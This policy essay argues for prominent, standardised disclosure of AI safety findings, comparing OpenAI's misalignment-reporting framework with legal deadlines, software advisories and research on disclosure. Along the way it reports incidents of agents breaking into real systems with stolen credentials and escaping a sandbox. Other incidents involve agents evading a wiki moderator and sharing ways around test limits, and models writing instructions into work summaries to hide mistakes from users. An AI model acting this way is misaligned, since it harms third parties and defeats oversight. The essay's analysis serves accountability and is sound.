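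Anthropic also gave this incident less prominence. The July post's title described its contents, whereas the January incident appeared in a lengthy "alignment assessment". Anthropic may have chosen this because its preliminary view was that the January case was no more severe than the others. Even so, the model had gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. The longer account also includes a detail in the model's favour that a headline would leave out. The model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it.

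OpenAI did not publicly mention the wiki until others had. According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, on 24 May. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents created backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Estimates of the total range from more than 15,000 edits (Fortune, 2026) to about 18,000 posts (the researchers' report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). The researchers found agents sharing answers and ways around the limits on their test environment.

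SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose to keep quiet. OpenAI explained its silence by saying that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

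The second reason has some merit, since people who already know that agents sometimes post where they shouldn't will learn less from another example. But an outsider had spent time cleaning up after these agents, which had then returned in far greater numbers and worked around that person. OpenAI was also the only judge of how closely the episode resembled earlier ones.

When a developer stays silent, volunteers end up compiling the public record without being able to see who ran the agents. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes a group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and nobody has linked most of the new sites to a particular company. OpenAI could presumably confirm or rule out its own involvement much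 faster than the volunteers can.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki report, OpenAI said that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. It promised a framework within weeks. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September 2026, along with reports on six incidents. The framework is voluntary. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describe how it works:

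1. Any employee can flag a possible incident and ask the company to disclose it.
2. Safety and alignment staff assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish.
3. They put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable.
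4. The published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the problem and what it will do next. OpenAI may publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

This improves on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which it concedes were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it often waited to collect several cases or added them to the system card for a new model. People who use the old model are likely to miss findings in the new model's card, since they have little reason to read it.

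The six cases show how long disclosure could take under the old approach. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered several of them on 25 May. OpenAI published them on 16 September, whereas twelve business days after discovery would have been 10 June. One of those cases seems to be even older. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an incident from October 2025 in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. This closely matches a case that OpenAI discovered in May.

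Customers had the most reason to want to know about the case involving GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, instances of the model wrote instructions into summaries of their own work to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. OpenAI discovered this on 9 July, the date on its current GPT-5.6 system card, so a customer who read the card that day would have waited another 69 days to learn about the finding.

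The framework is weakest for the most serious incidents because its large-investigation track has no deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in, the worst known case, would have gone on that track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). A company can publish a short notice early and a full report later, even though complex cases take longer and OpenAI may need to warn victims before it tells everyone else.

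OpenAI also cautions that the six reports are individual instances and shouldn't be used to measure how often its models misbehave. That is fair, but it means readers can't tell whether the problem is getting worse. Anthropic's July post was more helpful because it gave the number of test runs searched. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, although the later discovery shows the search was incomplete.

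### How the deadlines compare

Most existing deadlines send a report to officials and not to the public.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
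| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and national authorities |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cyber incidents at listed companies | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | The public |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, in products with digital elements | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency; the maker must also inform affected users |
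| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI chooses to disclose | Six or 12 business days; none for large investigations | The public |

The short deadlines in the AI laws apply to a narrow set of incidents. Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks the Hugging Face break-in would seemingly not have qualified under the California, New York or Illinois law. The European rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agent posts doesn't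 fit cleanly into any of the EU's reporting categories.

The SEC's rule requires a public filing, but the deadline runs only from when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, and what counts as unreasonable is open to argument. The rule also concerns harm to the company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's model broke into another listed company's network, the victim might therefore have a clearer duty to report than the developer.

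The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, has the most useful structure for complicated cases. A manufacturer sends a brief warning before it fully understands the problem, then adds detail in stages. If OpenAI did the same for large investigations, it could publish within days that an incident had occurred and whom it had affected, and publish the explanation later.

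All these deadlines depend on someone noticing the problem. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a 24-hour deadline would have made no difference during that time. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, made the same point about the wiki to Infosecurity Magazine: "You can't disclose what you can't see." A developer should therefore also have to say how often it searches its logs for incidents and when it last did so.

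Incident reporting also misses some capability findings. Suppose an outside tester discovers, a month after release, that a model can help novices make a known pathogen. Nobody has been hurt and no system has failed, so there is no incident to report. The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering this case. Signatories must update their model report and send the update to the AI Office when they have good reason to think that their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

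A rule on prominence could fill the gap by requiring the developer to correct its findings page. It would be reasonable to give the developer four business days after discovering that an entry is wrong to post a short notice, with a fuller account to follow. In July, Anthropic took four business days, from discovery on a Friday to a post the following Thursday, while dealing with three break-ins and an outside partner.

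### Why software makers separate advisories from release notes

Software companies faced a similar problem decades ago, because a customer reading release notes can easily overlook a line about security among the new buttons and faster loading times. They therefore publish a separate security advisory for a serious flaw. The advisory usually includes a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. It also lists a severity score from 0 to 10, the affected versions, the version that fixes the flaw, and any temporary workaround.

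An administrator with 500 machines can check the list of versions against them and start with the highest score. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, calls for much the same information: a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the problem.

Security researchers criticise companies that fix flaws without announcing them, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Customers who see only a routine update don't know they need to hurry. Fortinet, for example, fixed a serious flaw in its FortiWeb firewall in an October 2025 update but published no advisory until mid-November, after outside researchers had reported attacks. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers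 to describe flaws publicly once a fix is available, and to supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

AI developers can make unannounced fixes even more easily, because most customers use a model that runs on the developer's computers. They also sometimes fix a problem in their own app but leave it in the version that other companies build on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's weaker answers on self-harm. An advisory sent directly to those companies would have been much harder to miss than advice on page 80 of the card.

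OpenAI has a process for assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its products, but the process excludes model safety problems, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI sends reports of those problems elsewhere.

### An advisory for a model

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that each company issue its own CVE-style hazard numbers until a central body exists, though they admit this could lead to duplicates and confusion. The illustration below, which Anthropic did not write, applies their numbering style to one of Anthropic's July incidents.

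| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ASH-2026-0001 (an invented number) |
| Finding | In a hacking exercise, the model published malicious software on a real public site. The software ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into one company's network. |
| Model and conditions | Claude Mythos 5, without its usual safeguards, in a test environment that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked this. |
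| Frequency | One of 141,006 test runs searched |
| Earlier statements affected | The June card rates alignment risk "very low". Anthropic has since raised the rating to "low". |
| What customers should do | Check whether an agent's test environment can reach the internet. Don't rely on a prompt that tells the model it is offline. |
| Status | Open. Anthropic plans further training on this behaviour, and METR is investigating. |
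| Dates | Found 24 July 2026; published 30 July 2026 |

Software advisories have no real equivalent to the entry on earlier statements, but a model's advisory needs this entry. Without it, someone could read about the break-in and still rely on the old rating.

There is also no severity score. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest using the probability that a given input will produce the hazard, because the harm depends on where people use the system. For this incident, that probability would be tiny and would not reflect the harm to the company whose credentials the model stole. A plain description of the harm is better, with the threshold status included when the finding concerns a capability.

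### Why a capability can't be patched

A developer can't mark Mythos 5's ability to speed up work on a novel biological weapon as fixed, as it could a software bug, because the model draws on much of the same knowledge when it helps a researcher design a gene therapy. The developer can block certain questions, vet customers or withdraw the model, but these measures are closer to workarounds, and it can't impose them on stolen or downloaded copies. The status entry for a capability should therefore describe what currently limits the danger and what could remove that limit.

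Misbehaviour is somewhat easier to fix because further training can make it rarer, but it is hard to show that the misbehaviour is gone. Of the three models in Anthropic's July incidents, only the newest stopped once it had identified its target as real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident.

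The usual timing for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit dangerous capabilities. Researchers normally keep a flaw private until the maker has a fix, and OpenAI's policy likewise makes initial disclosures private. If developers waited for a fix before disclosing a capability, they might never disclose it. A short delay makes sense only if a new safeguard is nearly ready.

Lists of affected versions are also less reliable for AI models than for software. A bug usually enters a program in one version and is fixed in a later one. A dangerous capability can turn up in a model a year after its release, because somebody has built better tools around it or found a better way to prompt it. The model hasn't changed, so the developer issues no release notes or new system card, but the old card is now wrong. Later models from the same developer will probably have the capability as well. An advisory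 should include a date by which the developer will retest its older models, and the developer should update the list of affected models as results come in.

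## Whether prominent disclosure changes what readers do

Putting a finding at the front of a document could help readers notice it, change how they act, or change how the developer behaves because it expects people to see the finding. Most of the evidence comes from accounting, medicine and consumer credit. Clear presentation seems to help even experienced professionals notice and weigh information. What readers do next is much harder to predict, and in one heavily studied case a prominent warning may have done harm.

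### The same fact in different places

*Earnings* (Hirst and Hopkins, 2000) describes an experiment with 47 analysts and fund managers, who averaged 14 years' experience. Each valued a fictional maker of measuring instruments from one version of its accounts. In two of the versions, the company was economically identical and owned shares that had risen in value. In one, it kept the shares, and its profit appeared flat. In the other, it sold some each year and bought similar ones back, which moved the gains into reported profit and made profit appear to grow by 11% a year.

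The analysts had enough information to detect this, but their average valuation was $15.78 for the company that had traded its investments and $11.25 for its twin. A third group saw a company whose 11% growth came from higher sales and valued it at $16.31, only slightly more than the company that had merely traded investments.

Hirst and Hopkins then recruited 62 more analysts and gave them a short table of the gains. Some saw it in a separate statement immediately after the income statement, and others saw it in the statement of changes in equity, which analysts had rated among the least useful parts of a company's accounts. The comparison group was 34 analysts from the first experiment, who had no such table.

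| Where analysts could see the gains | Company that traded its shares | Identical company that kept them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table; they had to work it out | $15.78 | $11.25 | $4.53 |
| Statement of changes in equity | $14.81 | $12.49 | $2.32 |
| Separate statement after the income statement | $13.40 | $12.57 | $0.83 |

The correct gap is zero. Hirst and Hopkins concluded that the separate statement corrected the analysts' mistake and the equity statement didn't, but their figures support a weaker claim. Their test statistics imply a standard error of about $1.25 for each of the last two gaps, so the $1.49 difference between them has a standard error of nearly $1.80 and could easily be chance. The fall from $4.53 to $0.83 is more convincing, at a little over two standard errors, although the analysts in the first row had taken part earlier.

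The experiment is decent evidence that experts benefit when a company does the comparison for them, but only suggestive evidence that the position of the comparison matters. A developer that copied a raw score from page 79 to page 1 might achieve little unless it also printed the previous model's score beside it and explained the difference.

Maines and McDaniel (2000), in *Effects of comprehensive-income characteristics on nonprofessional investors' judgments*, ran a similar test on people who don't invest for a living. Their participants took account of how volatile the gains were only when the gains appeared in a separate statement of comprehensive income, not in the equity statement. The format affected how much weight people gave the information, but not whether they picked it up or how they evaluated it.

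Readers who find the UK AI Security Institute's 14% sabotage figure on page 130 of a system card may reasonably discount it, because its placement suggests that the developer considered it less important. A common reply to worries about long system cards is that anyone can search a PDF or ask a chatbot to summarise it, but this helps readers find a result without changing how they interpret its placement.

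Both experiments dealt with one kind of investment gain and asked participants to judge an invented company. Participants did not have to search 300 pages for the information, so placement could well have a larger effect in a system card.

### Changed text that few people compare

Real annual reports are closer to system cards in length. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) covers the quarterly and annual reports of US public companies from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report had 44,430 words. Over the period, these reports grew about sixfold in length, and the number of changes from one year's text to the next grew twelvefold.

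The researchers scored how similar each report was to the previous year's. One of their four measures, cosine similarity, compares word counts and equals 1 when the counts are identical. In their example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words, so the score is 5 ÷ √(5 × 6), or 0.91. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two words with the first sentence, so the score is 2 ÷ √(5 × 5), or 0.40.

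They then calculated the return from buying the companies that changed their reports least and betting against those that changed them most. It was up to 7% a year more than standard models of risk would predict, or over 22% using only changes in the risk factors section. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, but did move months later, when the news that the changes had foreshadowed arrived.

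The clues in company reports can be small, as they were at Baxter, a medical products company. In its report for 2008 it said that "additional charges" relating to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In the next report, filed on 23 February 2010, it wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned recalls 50% more often. The share price didn't react for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on infusion pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

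The result for risk factors suggests that a separate section is not enough to make readers notice changes. Risk factors already have their own labelled section, and investors still missed the changes there, presumably because they expected to see last year's text again. If the findings page in a system card is much the same at every release, experienced readers could start skipping it too.

Cohen and colleagues also found some evidence about what helps. They used the SEC website's download logs to identify reports for which many investors had also downloaded the previous year's version. Changes in the text of those reports predicted later returns less strongly, as you would expect if readers who compare documents notice more. Investors also responded better when the company made the comparison itself, with phrases such as "compared to last year". These results favour including an entry on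 the findings page for what has changed since the last model, and marking new wording in the margin.

This research is observational, and the researchers inferred inattention from the timing of price movements without watching investors read. If the inference is right, the lesson for AI is discouraging, because an investor who spots a change in a company's report before others do can profit from it, while a customer, journalist or official who compares two system cards usually gets no such reward.

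### What a boxed warning did to prescribing

The FDA's warning on antidepressants for young people received plenty of attention. In an analysis of trials in children and adolescents, the FDA found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common among those taking the drugs as among those taking a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). It issued an advisory in 2003, announced a boxed warning for under-18s in October 2004, and extended the warning to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely, but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

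*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used records from 11 US health plans covering 7.5 million people between 2000 and 2010. It projected the trends from before the warnings forward and compared them with the actual figures for the second year after. It used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts.

| Age group | Subject of the warning? | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
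|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | Yes | Down 31% | Up 22% |
| Young adults | Partly, from 2007 | Down 24% | Up 34% |
| Older adults | No | Down 15% | No clear change |

The fall among older adults is a spillover, since the warning wasn't about them. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

Researchers still disagree about whether the warning led to more suicidal behaviour. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a team led by Stephen Soumerai, who had also worked on the Lu study, found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and judged 11 rigorous enough to rely on. Several of the 11 found that mental health care declined after the warnings and that drug poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. According to Patient Care Online (2024), Soumerai recommended that the FDA consider moving the boxed warning into the list of routine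 warnings, or perhaps removing it.

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warning and criticise the research that blames it for suicides. They also argue that a study claiming trials had found no added risk of suicidality from the antidepressant fluoxetine probably used an invalid measure. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* likewise accuses some critics of the warning of cherry-picking periods in which prescriptions fell while suicides rose. The dispute continues in a reply published by the Cato Institute (2026), in which a defender of the warning rejects a claim that the trial evidence was "mixed and inconclusive".

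The defenders are right that timing alone can't establish the cause, and poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts because they include accidents and miss other methods. The evidence for the drop in prescribing is stronger, since the drop was large, began with the warnings and appeared across several studies. Whether it led to more deaths remains uncertain.

The evidence on monitoring is thin, but it should worry anyone designing a warning. Only one of the 11 studies measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no increase. If that is typical, doctors responded to the warning by treating fewer people, which was easier than seeing the same people more often. Customers of an AI developer might respond similarly. A company that reads that a model gives worse answers on self-harm could add its own protections, as Anthropic advises, or switch to a model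 whose developer never ran the test. Switching would look cautious but might leave users worse off. A findings page should therefore include advice on what customers ought to do.

Press coverage of a warning may matter more than how prominently the warning is displayed. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* tracked use of the main class of antidepressants in the Netherlands and the UK from 2000 to 2010. Use changed during periods of intense coverage, especially among young people, but the changes were temporary and total use doubled over the decade. In the US, boxed warnings on antipsychotics for people with Parkinson's disease and on attention-deficit drugs for children did not reduce use, possibly because they received less press coverage.

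Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications about 16 drugs or classes of drug, a third of them about antidepressants. When the FDA asked for more monitoring, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug, and monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected others. Some communications had a strong immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none.

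### Consumers and the people who read for them

Consumers may do even less with a disclosure than doctors do. Since the CARD Act of 2009, US credit card statements have had to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years, and how much interest that would save compared with minimum payments. This disclosure is unusually good because it is short and specific to the reader, and it arrives every month with a bill that requires a decision.

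In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied the effects of the US CARD Act using data on 160 million accounts, comparing consumer credit cards with small-business cards, which the act didn't cover. The act required statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. Slightly more customers began paying that amount, but the researchers found no evidence that customers paid off more overall. The act's limits on fees worked far better. The researchers estimated that the act's provisions together saved consumers $11.9 billion a year.

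Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, think such results are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) they argue that lawmakers keep requiring disclosures because these are cheap and hard to oppose, although they rarely work. People face too many unfamiliar decisions, don't understand much of what they receive, and would often rather have advice than information. Each disclosure may be reasonable by itself, but no reader has time for them all.

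Defenders of disclosure reply that ordinary people don't have to read anything if journalists, analysts or consumer groups do and pass on the important parts, as happened with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But the accounting research shows that these intermediaries can also miss or misjudge what is disclosed. The analysts who misjudged Hirst and Hopkins's company each followed 52 companies on average, and the investors who missed the changes at Baxter included professionals with strong reasons to look. Because intermediaries are short of time, a page that saves them an hour could matter more than one aimed directly at the public.

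Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest against disclosures that ask individuals to protect themselves. Individuals can hardly do that in response to a finding on biological weapons. If the findings page changes anything in that case, it will be because an official, an insurer or a large customer acts on it, or because the developer acts before publishing.

### How companies respond

Many companies put information in the less visible place when they have a choice. US accounting standard-setters preferred a separate statement for the gains that Hirst and Hopkins studied, but in 1997 they allowed the equity statement as well. Jordan and Clark, in *Comprehensive Income*, found that 63% of a sample of financial companies used the equity statement. The choice was associated with the size of the gains or losses and with whether they were good or bad news. The standard-setters withdrew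 the equity statement option in 2011. A rule on system cards that let developers choose where to put findings could have similar results.

Legal pressure also changes what companies write, though not always usefully. Cohen and colleagues classed 86% of the changes in company reports as negative in tone, and suggest this is partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that companies left out. They also cite research by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits revise their cautionary language more, but don't remove old warnings when the risk falls. The warnings accumulate, which gives readers more reason to ignore them. A disclosure rule for AI developers would need to let them retire old findings as well as require them to add new ones.

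One hope is that developers will fix problems to avoid having to feature them. There is some evidence that publicity prompts AI developers to act, although it comes from incidents rather than from findings displayed prominently in model cards. Anthropic searched its old test logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI wrote its disclosure framework after outsiders exposed the wiki episode. In both cases, disclosure changed what a developer did, whether or not any customers changed what they did.

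A developer that must feature every bad result could also respond by running fewer tests or choosing easier ones. The accounting and drug research offers little evidence about this, because companies must report profits and drug makers must run trials before selling a new drug, while AI developers have far more freedom over what they measure.

### What is known about AI documentation

Research on model cards has concentrated on their contents. Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten cards, five of which were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Only two of those five included a risk assessment. Five cards are too few to prove much, but people downloaded the other three models even though their cards had no risk assessment.

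*What's documented in AI?*, the study of 32,000 model cards, also tested adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had no card or only a sparse one. The new cards were moderately associated with more weekly downloads. Readers seem to respond to documentation, but a card that helps people use a model also advertises it. The result doesn't show how readers respond when the new information is a warning, or when a warning moves from page 79 to page 1.

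An experiment could directly test whether prominent disclosure changes what readers do. The self-harm finding in the Fable 5 card would suit such a test because there is a right way to respond to it. Fable 5 did much better with Anthropic's system prompt than without it, so a company building its own app should add similar instructions.

1. Participants imagine that they are launching an app to support students. They get 30 minutes, a launch post and a full-length system card, and then write the app's instructions.
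2. Each participant randomly receives one of three versions of the card. The finding appears only in the body, or as a sentence in the executive summary, or on a findings page with both scores and the recommended action.
3. Afterwards, participants list the model's main weaknesses from memory. This measures noticing. They then rate how serious each one is, which measures weight.
4. The researchers check whether the app's instructions include protections for users at risk. This measures action.
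5. Participants also say whether they would use the model to sort invoices. If those who saw the findings page refuse more often, the warning has spilled over to a use it has nothing to do with.
6. To test for warning fatigue, half the participants first work through three other releases whose findings pages contain nothing serious.

Testing whether readers notice a finding would take fewer participants than testing whether they act on it. Suppose that 20% of people notice the finding in the body and 40% notice it on a findings page. About 80 participants per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% add protections in one version and 15% in another, the researchers would need nearly 700 people per version, or about 2,000 altogether, for the same chance of detecting the difference. (The rates of noticing and adding protections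 are invented.) Professionals are hard to recruit in such numbers, so it would make sense to test noticing on people who choose models for companies and action on a larger group of programmers.

A developer could run a more realistic test by emailing its own customers a finding and a set of recommended instructions. It would email customers in random order over two weeks and count how many early recipients adopted the instructions before the rest received the message. The test would involve real products, and no customer would wait more than two weeks for the warning.

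Neither test would measure the effect on developers. For that, researchers would have to compare which tests developers drop, how often they delay a release, and how many problems they fix before publishing, both before a rule takes effect and after. Because there are only a dozen or so companies to compare and their models change every few months, researchers would probably learn more from internal documents and interviews than from statistics.

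## Whether separate disclosure should be required by law

The research on prominence gives some support to a findings page, but requiring one by law is a bigger step because developers would lose control over part of their own documents. In the United States, the law would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies publish things.

### The case for a requirement

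An average system card takes about two hours to read. If 5,000 companies (an invented number) each had one employee read the card for a new model, they would spend 10,000 hours on it. Reading the sample findings page for Mythos 5 would take the same people just over 80 hours in total. The developer already knows what it found and could probably write the page in a few days. In practice, most of those companies wouldn't read the card, so the page would mainly help people who would otherwise know nothing about the findings.

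Developers have a reason not to write such a page voluntarily. A company that puts its regressions on page 1 looks worse than a rival that leaves them on page 79, even if the rival's model is more dangerous. Simula argues that the regressions it found deserve serious attention because several developers share the problem, though its summary doesn't propose a law. If every developer had to publish the same page, none would be at a disadvantage for being candid. A legal requirement would also help readers compare models. The credit card table is useful because every lender has to print it, and the standard structure that Sidhpurwala and colleagues want would achieve little if only one company adopted it.

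The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues more broadly for transparency laws in a brief defending a California law on training data. It says that large AI companies have a monopoly on information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break it and help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. Informing citizens matters more for dangerous capabilities, because most of the people a pathogen could kill aren't the companies' customers.

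Companies might divide over a rule on prominence much as they did over SB 53. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic supported the bill early but preferred a federal approach, while OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support and warned about a patchwork of state rules. Industry lobby groups opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. Most of these concerns were about inconsistency between states, which a required page would make worse if each state designed its own.

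### Objections and replies

A developer required to display bad results prominently can avoid doing so by not running the test. No rule on presentation can prevent this, but it can make the gap visible by requiring the developer to write "Not tested" beside each listed danger it hasn't tested for.

Less candid writing is harder to detect. If Anthropic had been required to put its warning about theft by a hostile state on the page that plaintiffs' lawyers would read first, the company's lawyers might have softened it. The prospectus was already vaguer on that point than the card.

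Developers may also worry about how governments will react. Simula reports that an emergency US export-control directive, citing immediate national security concerns, led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide. Simula doesn't claim that anything in the card prompted the directive, but a company that has been through this may hesitate before writing "near the threshold" in a box on page 1. Exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, as SB 53 does, would reduce the fear of lawsuits but not of export controls, so this objection partly holds even against a well-drafted law.

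Critics are probably right that forms will lead to box-ticking. A legislature can require a sentence of evidence and a page reference beside each verdict, but some developers will still write as little as they can. Even so, a form should be judged against what readers get now. Even a page with "near the threshold" and "worse than the last model" in the right boxes would have given readers more information about novel weapons than Anthropic's launch post did.

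Another objection is that a frightening warning can be good advertising, as critics said of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was too powerful for general release and reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had escaped a test sandbox and posted details of its exploit on public websites. A researcher learned of the escape from an email the model sent him.

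An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, takes the suspicion seriously. The announcement brought Anthropic press coverage it could not have bought, and the company was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. But the writer points out that withholding the model cost Anthropic revenue, and that a company mainly interested in sales would have hidden the sandbox escape. The writer concludes that Anthropic's chief executive was probably sincere, the threat was probably real, and the company benefited anyway.

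That seems right, although the point about revenue is weaker than it looks, because scarcity can make a product more desirable and Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Lawmakers don't have to settle Anthropic's motives to write a disclosure rule. The claim that a model finds flaws in every major browser works equally well as a warning and as an advertisement, but worse answers about self-harm don't attract buyers. If developers have to list such regressions alongside dangerous capabilities, their disclosures will be poor advertising.

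Prominent disclosure might also help attackers choose a model. If every developer used the same form, even an unskilled attacker could quickly compare several developers' models and pick the one with the strongest abilities and the weakest safeguards. This risk is probably greatest for models that anyone can download.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies these laws cover. The United States Studies Centre counted only three models above SB 53's thresholds soon after the governor signed it. The expensive part is testing, which a rule on presentation doesn't require. A small developer that has run no dangerous-capability tests could fill in the page within minutes by writing "Not tested" in every row, and that would be important for its customers to know.

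Opponents can also argue that expert readers already find important disclosures in model cards without pay, as when they forced Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible within two days. But nobody is responsible for what these readers skip. Under a mandate they would keep reading the cards, and the separate disclosure would show them where to start.

### What the First Amendment allows

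US courts treat a law that makes a company publish information as a regulation of the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a court might apply, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer (1985) | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws survive |
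| Central Hudson (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Some laws survive |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive |

Courts used to review most factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. That became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres publish statements about their services. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the statements concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

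Companies have since argued, with mixed results, that a scientific dispute also counts as a controversy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let a city require shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But courts have struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

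Judge Smith's opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is an awkward precedent for laws that would compel risk reports. California had required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, such as hate speech and disinformation. The state called this a transparency measure about a product, but Smith asked, "transparency into what?" In his view, the law made companies restate their policies in the state's language and reveal opinions on contentious subjects, such as whether posts about election fraud were misinformation.

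Smith therefore treated the reports as non-commercial speech, and the law probably failed strict scrutiny, even though a company without a definition could say it had none and users might find the reports helpful. If those points were enough to save the law, he reasoned, a state could make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations and call that consumer information. California settled in February 2025 and paid $345,576 towards X's legal costs, according to AEI, a free-market think tank.

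A federal court has since considered a disclosure law written for AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. xAI asked the court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied the Central Hudson test rather than Zauderer, which the Supreme Court has seldom used outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

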